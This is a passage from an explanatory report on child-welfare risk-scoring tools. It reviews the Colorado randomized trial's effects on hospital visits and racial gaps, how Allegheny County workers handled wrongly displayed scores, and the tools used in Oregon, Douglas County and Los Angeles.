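The page could combine the two displays by first giving the removal rate for the whole same-score group, then the rate among the 50 children in that group who are most similar to the current child. If the agency had removed 44 of all 200 children but 20 of the most similar 50, the rates would be 22 percent and 40 percent, with an interval from 28 to 54 percent for the second. The screener would learn that children like this one may be at higher risk than their score suggests, which neither the overall rate nor two vivid histories could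 establish. The builder would have to choose how to measure similarity before looking at the outcomes, because weighting age or referrals differently could change the result.

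## What happened when agencies used scores in practice

Child protection agencies have used risk scores on real families since 2016, and a county in Colorado tested its tool in a randomized trial. The tool's screen included a chart of how often children were removed from their homes at each score. This makes the trial closer to a field test of displaying past outcomes than any of the experiments with similar cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody.

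### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals over 17 months. They don't name the county, but a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer. The first time a household came up, the software randomly assigned whether the team could see its score, and the children kept that assignment if someone reported them again. Teams looked up every referral in the tool, but for control households it showed no score, and the note taker wrote "No Score".

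For the other households, the screen displayed the highest score among the children most prominently and listed each child's score to the side. In the example that Grimon and Mills reproduce, three children score 16, 15 and 17, and 17 is the most prominent. A chart in the bottom left corner showed the chance of removal within two years, from less than 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at 20. Unlike Sibyl's page, the chart covered every score at once. The screen did not show factor distributions or reasons for a score.

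Workers were free to ignore the tool, though managers encouraged them to use it. Teams recorded a score in their notes for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available, and they did so about equally often for low and high scores. They probably looked at scores more often than this, because some teams may not have written them down.

### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills judged the tool mainly by statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions affect much less than they affect removals. They counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial. The table compares the children whose teams had access to the tool with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

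| Kind of visit | Visits per 100 control children | Difference with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

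The trial's best known result is a 21 percent drop in injury visits, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. All six differences are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent evidence because one visit can count under several headings.

Grimon and Mills combined the six counts into a harm index by putting them on a common scale and averaging them. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool (p = 0.046). Children whom the agency removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so the tool's effect was about a tenth of that gap. The improvement was largest among the worst-off children. About 1.5 percent of the control group fell in the top 1 percent of the whole sample for harm, compared with 0.6 percent of the tool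 group.

The result for the index is only just statistically significant. Grimon and Mills registered the kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst-off children. They tried four other ways of combining the visits, which gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. The developers, who ran the randomization, made a coding error that overwrote the status of 238 children, and the analysis leaves them out. The score also became available for another 80 control children partway through. If none of those 80 had any of the visits in the index, which is the assumption least favorable to the tool, the p-value for the index rises to 0.10.

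None of this suggests that the tool did harm. The trial is much stronger evidence than a comparison of the years before and after a launch, but it is a single trial in one county with a fairly wide margin of error.

### How the teams used the score

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and at each score the share was nearly the same in both groups. The improvement therefore did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring children.

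A decision can reasonably differ from the score because the current allegation often settles it, and the score doesn't include that allegation. Many high-scoring children also already had an open case or a recent investigation. In the year before their referral, the agency had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

Grimon and Mills think the tool helped teams choose better among children with similar scores. Children whom teams screened out had less harm afterward if the team had the tool (0.06 standard deviations less, though chance would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100). The difference was largest among screened-out children with a score of 20, whose harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams had no tool and 0.1 above it when they did. Among the children investigators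 visited, they found injuries on about 11 percent of those whose team had the tool and 6 percent of those whose team worked without it.

When teams had the tool, their notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to include words about timing, such as "prior" or "new". Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool helped because a ready-made summary of the family's history let teams spend less effort searching the records and more considering how the new allegation fitted that history. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

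The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had used the score alone and investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favor, that children whom workers investigated but the score would have screened out would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, workers with the tool did at least about as well as the score alone, which would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families. The comparison depends on how much good an investigation does, which nobody knows exactly, but it gives no reason to take the decision away from the team.

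### Investigations of Black children

Without the tool, teams screened in about half of the Black children and about 30 percent of the others, and adjusting for the risk score hardly changed this gap. With the tool, the gap was 13 percentage points smaller, but the margin of error runs from 34 points smaller to 8 points larger, so this result alone can't establish that the tool reduced the gap.

The evidence is stronger for children in the lower half of the scores. Their gap in the control group was 43 points in the regression (60 in the paper's text), and the tool removed nearly all of it. Chance would produce a change that large about 3 times in 100. But the whole sample had only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. The main analysis also counted children of unknown race, 29 percent of the sample, as white. When Grimon and Mills used the full 1 to 20 scale,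 as they had planned before the trial, or added race information from hospital records, the reduction was no longer clearly different from zero.

Gaps in hospital-recorded harm also seemed to shrink, by an estimated 62 percent for Black children (p = 0.55) and by 55 to 82 percent for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children (p-values from 0.10 to 0.17). An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result for these gaps, but Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to a statistical software error. Allegheny County's review cites the 2022 version of the trial paper for a 50 percent cut in the racial gap in investigations but gives no margin of error, so readers could easily think the finding is firmer than it is.

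### A chart that stayed out of the discussion

The chart was on the screen whenever workers looked up a score, but the workers appear to have discussed only the score, according to Grimon and Mills. One set of notes begins with the three children's scores, 8, 2 and 1, without any percentages. It then mentions that the family had used a crisis center and that the children had no marks or bruises. The team screened the report out and offered voluntary services.

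A score of 15 out of 20 sounds like three quarters of the way to the worst possible case, but with a 14 percent chance of removal, 86 of every 100 such children would still be at home two years later. The trial's workers had the kind of information that Sibyl's screeners had lacked, but they seem not to have discussed it.

The screen's layout probably contributed to the absence of percentages from the discussion, since the score was the most prominent thing on it and the chart sat in a corner. The procedure also asked the note taker to write down the score but not the rate, so a team could have talked about the percentage without the notes showing it. Some workers may have memorized the chart and thought of a 15 as "about one in seven" without saying so. The absence of percentages is therefore good evidence that displaying a rate doesn't guarantee that a team will talk about it, but weaker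 evidence that the rate had no influence.

The trial doesn't show whether the chart contributed to the drop in hospital visits or kept the drop from being larger, because teams had either the whole tool, including the chart, or no score at all. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, helped by drawing attention to the family's history. They list how such information is presented as a subject for future research.

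The trial's design would also have hidden a benefit of the chart, if there was one, because the same workers handled families in both groups and the chart was the same for every family. A worker who learned from it that a long history often doesn't end in removal would still know this when handling a control family. If that knowledge improved decisions, it would have improved them in both groups. Grimon and Mills found no sign that workers changed how they handled control families, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. A test of the chart would need to assign some workers or offices to screens with it and others to screens without it.

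### How old the rates were

Grimon and Mills don't say which years the rates on the chart came from. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 referral records from 2010 to 2014, covering the trial county and others in Colorado. If the chart used the same data, its referrals were 6 to 12 years old during the trial, and many came from other counties.

It's also unclear whether the rates were observed or predicted. The panel's heading, "Placement Rates by Risk Category", suggests a count of past removals, like the one on Sibyl's page, but the paper's text calls the figures a "predicted likelihood", which suggests a model output. Observed and predicted rates would differ if the model were poorly calibrated. A line under the chart giving its source and years would have answered both questions.

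The agency removed about 2 percent of the children in the sample during the trial, far below the highest rate on the chart, 48 percent. Only part of the difference is because the 2 percent is an average over all scores. About 28 percent of the children had scores from 16 to 20, where the rate on the chart is above 14 percent. Those children alone should bring the two-year rate for the whole sample to at least 0.28 × 14, or about 4 percent.

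The rest of the gap could be due to shorter follow-up. The chart covers the two years after a referral, but the trial lasted 17 months, so no child was followed for two full years, and a child who entered in the final month was followed for only a few weeks. Another table in the paper gives a removal rate of 3.5 percent for the control group, apparently because it follows the children for longer. The sample also left out emergency reports that went to an investigator before the tool could produce a score, and those probably include some of the children most likely to be removed. The agency may also have become less willing to remove children since the years covered by the chart. The 2 percent figure is consistent with each of these explanations. A fair check would follow every child for two years and compare the removal rate at each score with the rate in the chart.

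There is better evidence that the score ranks children correctly. The model's AUC was 0.76, a little above the 0.72 that an internal report gave for Allegheny County's tool. Grimon and Mills divided the control children into five groups by score and found that the harm index rose with the score. The developers did not have the hospital records behind the index when they built the model, so it could not have learned patterns specific to them. Removals and investigators' own risk ratings also rose with the score, and the pattern held across racial, ethnic, gender and income groups.

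### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In the Colorado trial, teams presumably saw the scores the model had produced. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the tool to show wrong scores for some families during its first year and a half. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether workers can recognize when a score is wrong.

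The tool collected its data while the worker was handling the call. Some of the database queries wrongly returned zero, so a child with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. The county later recalculated the scores, which gave the researchers both the displayed score and the correct one. The two were usually the same or close. The study covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's launch in August 2016. It left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate.

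Workers responded to the tool by changing which referrals they screened in, though the overall share stayed at about 45 percent. A correct score would have marked some referrals as "mandatory screen-ins", which workers could screen out only with a supervisor's approval. The share of these referrals that workers screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Yet workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. After the visit, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15 percent in the second. Workers screened in referrals that should have been labeled mandatory about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the displayed label was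 correct.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they screened in cases with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, they resisted the errors somewhat, investigating 57 percent of the referrals that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all the referrals it had marked that way.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors think it mattered that workers could still hear the allegation and look up the records themselves, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The workers may not have realized that a score was wrong, but could have reached the right decision by reading the family's history and giving the score little weight. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well. The opened cases are also not fully independent confirmation, because the investigators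 worked for the same agency and could see the same history.

### What a display would have done with a wrong score

The screen in Allegheny County did not show the factor values behind a score or explain the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the tidy summary and stopped checking the original records, which would have made the errors more dangerous.

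The type of display would also have affected whether a worker could notice the error. In the invented model used earlier, the thirteen-year-old with five earlier referrals and an active court case has a 14 percent chance of removal. If the queries had returned zero for both factors, his total would have fallen from −1.8 to −4.0 and his probability to about 2 percent. A page of past cases with the lower score would have described those cases accurately, and their low removal rate would have made the wrong score look well supported. A similar-case display that used the same faulty data would have retrieved other teenagers with no history. Only a list of his own factors would have shown "no earlier referrals", which a worker who had just read about five could recognize as false.

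A page about a group can't show that a child is in the wrong group. To find that error, someone would need to see the child's own values alongside the page, as Sibyl's Case-Specific Details page allows, and compare those values with the records.

Allegheny County now shows screeners less than it once did. According to its Department of Human Services, a screener no longer sees a number when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home. Instead, the screen shows the words "high-risk protocol" and sets the decision to screen in. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. The labels make the recommendation clear, but screeners can't tell an 18 from a 20.

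The county's review summarizes interviews that Anna Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, in which screeners did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different information to see how the score changed, as Sibyl's Sandbox lets users do. Others felt pressure to follow the score. The review concludes that screeners trusted the tool less because they knew too little about it.

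The county's evidence on race is larger than Colorado's but comes from comparisons over time. In a study that the review cites, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children with the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool launched. The researchers compared this change with referrals that the tool did not cover, which helps rule out other causes. Two of the study's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, have led the development of such tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

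### Oregon's "similar cases"

Oregon followed Allegheny County's example and built a statewide tool. In a November 2019 report, Oregon's Department of Human Services says that the prediction guides a decision by showing "how similar cases tended to proceed in the past". The report describes a screen that gives each child two scores from 1 to 4 rather than listing past cases. One score is for the chance of removal if the agency investigates, and the other is for the chance of a later investigation if it doesn't. The past cases are similar only in that the model gave them comparable probabilities.

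The same report contains the information such a page would need. The developers applied the model to the records of 144,166 children and counted what happened in the next two years. For each child, they used only versions of the model built without that child or that referral.

| Removal score | Share of children | Removal rate, screened-out children | Removal rate, investigated children | Removal rate, all children | Share investigated |
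|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 34% |
| 2 | 61% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 47% |
| 3 | 21% | 11% | 20% | 16% | 55% |
| 4 | 3% | 40% | 62% | 55% | 67% |

This is a better summary than Sibyl's page or the Colorado chart because it gives the number of cases, uses records that were not used in the prediction, and separates investigated from screened-out children. Among screened-out children with the top score, 40 percent were in foster care at some point within two years. A supervisor would surely want to know this, but a screener who was told only that the child scored a 4 would not learn it.

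In the table, the removal rate is 16 percent for a score of 3 and 55 percent for a score of 4. The scale has only four points, so a child just below the boundary between those scores could look much safer than a nearly identical child just above it. Oregon chose the short scale because its developers worried that with scores from 1 to 100, a worker might investigate girls who scored above 40 but boys only if they scored above 50.

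Oregon set different cut-offs for different racial and ethnic groups to make the model's error rates more equal. Its measure of balance, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy in predicting removal fell from 81 to 79 percent. Because the cut-offs differ, two children with the same predicted probability can get different scores if they belong to different groups. A page giving one removal rate for everyone with a score of 3 would combine groups with different cut-offs, so Oregon would have needed to show the rate for each group as well.

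It is hard to establish whether the tool improved decisions. Oregon DHS's *Safety Along the Life of a Case* lists what the state expected by December 2019, including fewer investigations of children with scores of 1 or 2 and more of children with scores of 3 or 4. It also reports that Oregon had centralized its hotline, changed its screening practice and hired 70 percent new staff from outside child welfare at about the same time, which would make it difficult to isolate the effect of any one change.

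In June 2022, NPR reported that Oregon was dropping artificial intelligence from child abuse cases. Grimon and Mills cite the story as an example of states holding back such tools over concerns about bias. Oregon had done more than most to address bias in its model, which suggests that technical fixes may not be enough to keep a tool in use.

### Douglas County and Los Angeles

Douglas County began a year-long randomized trial of its version of the Colorado tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. This is probably the trial that Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues evaluated in a Colorado agency. They estimated that the tool shortened the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, or half a minute on a ten-minute case. They also saw some change in which families the agency investigated. But the pandemic disrupted the study,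 and it was too small to detect effects on children. Such effects were also harder to detect because the researchers randomized by team and day, so a family reported repeatedly could have a score at one meeting and none at the next.

Los Angeles County began using a risk model in three offices in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) documents the first version. About a year later, the agency said that it was referring more families to community services, receiving fewer repeat reports and making fewer errors in investigations (GCN, 2022). These are the agency's claims about its own program. Schools and courts were also recovering from the pandemic that year, which could have changed the number of reports even without the model.
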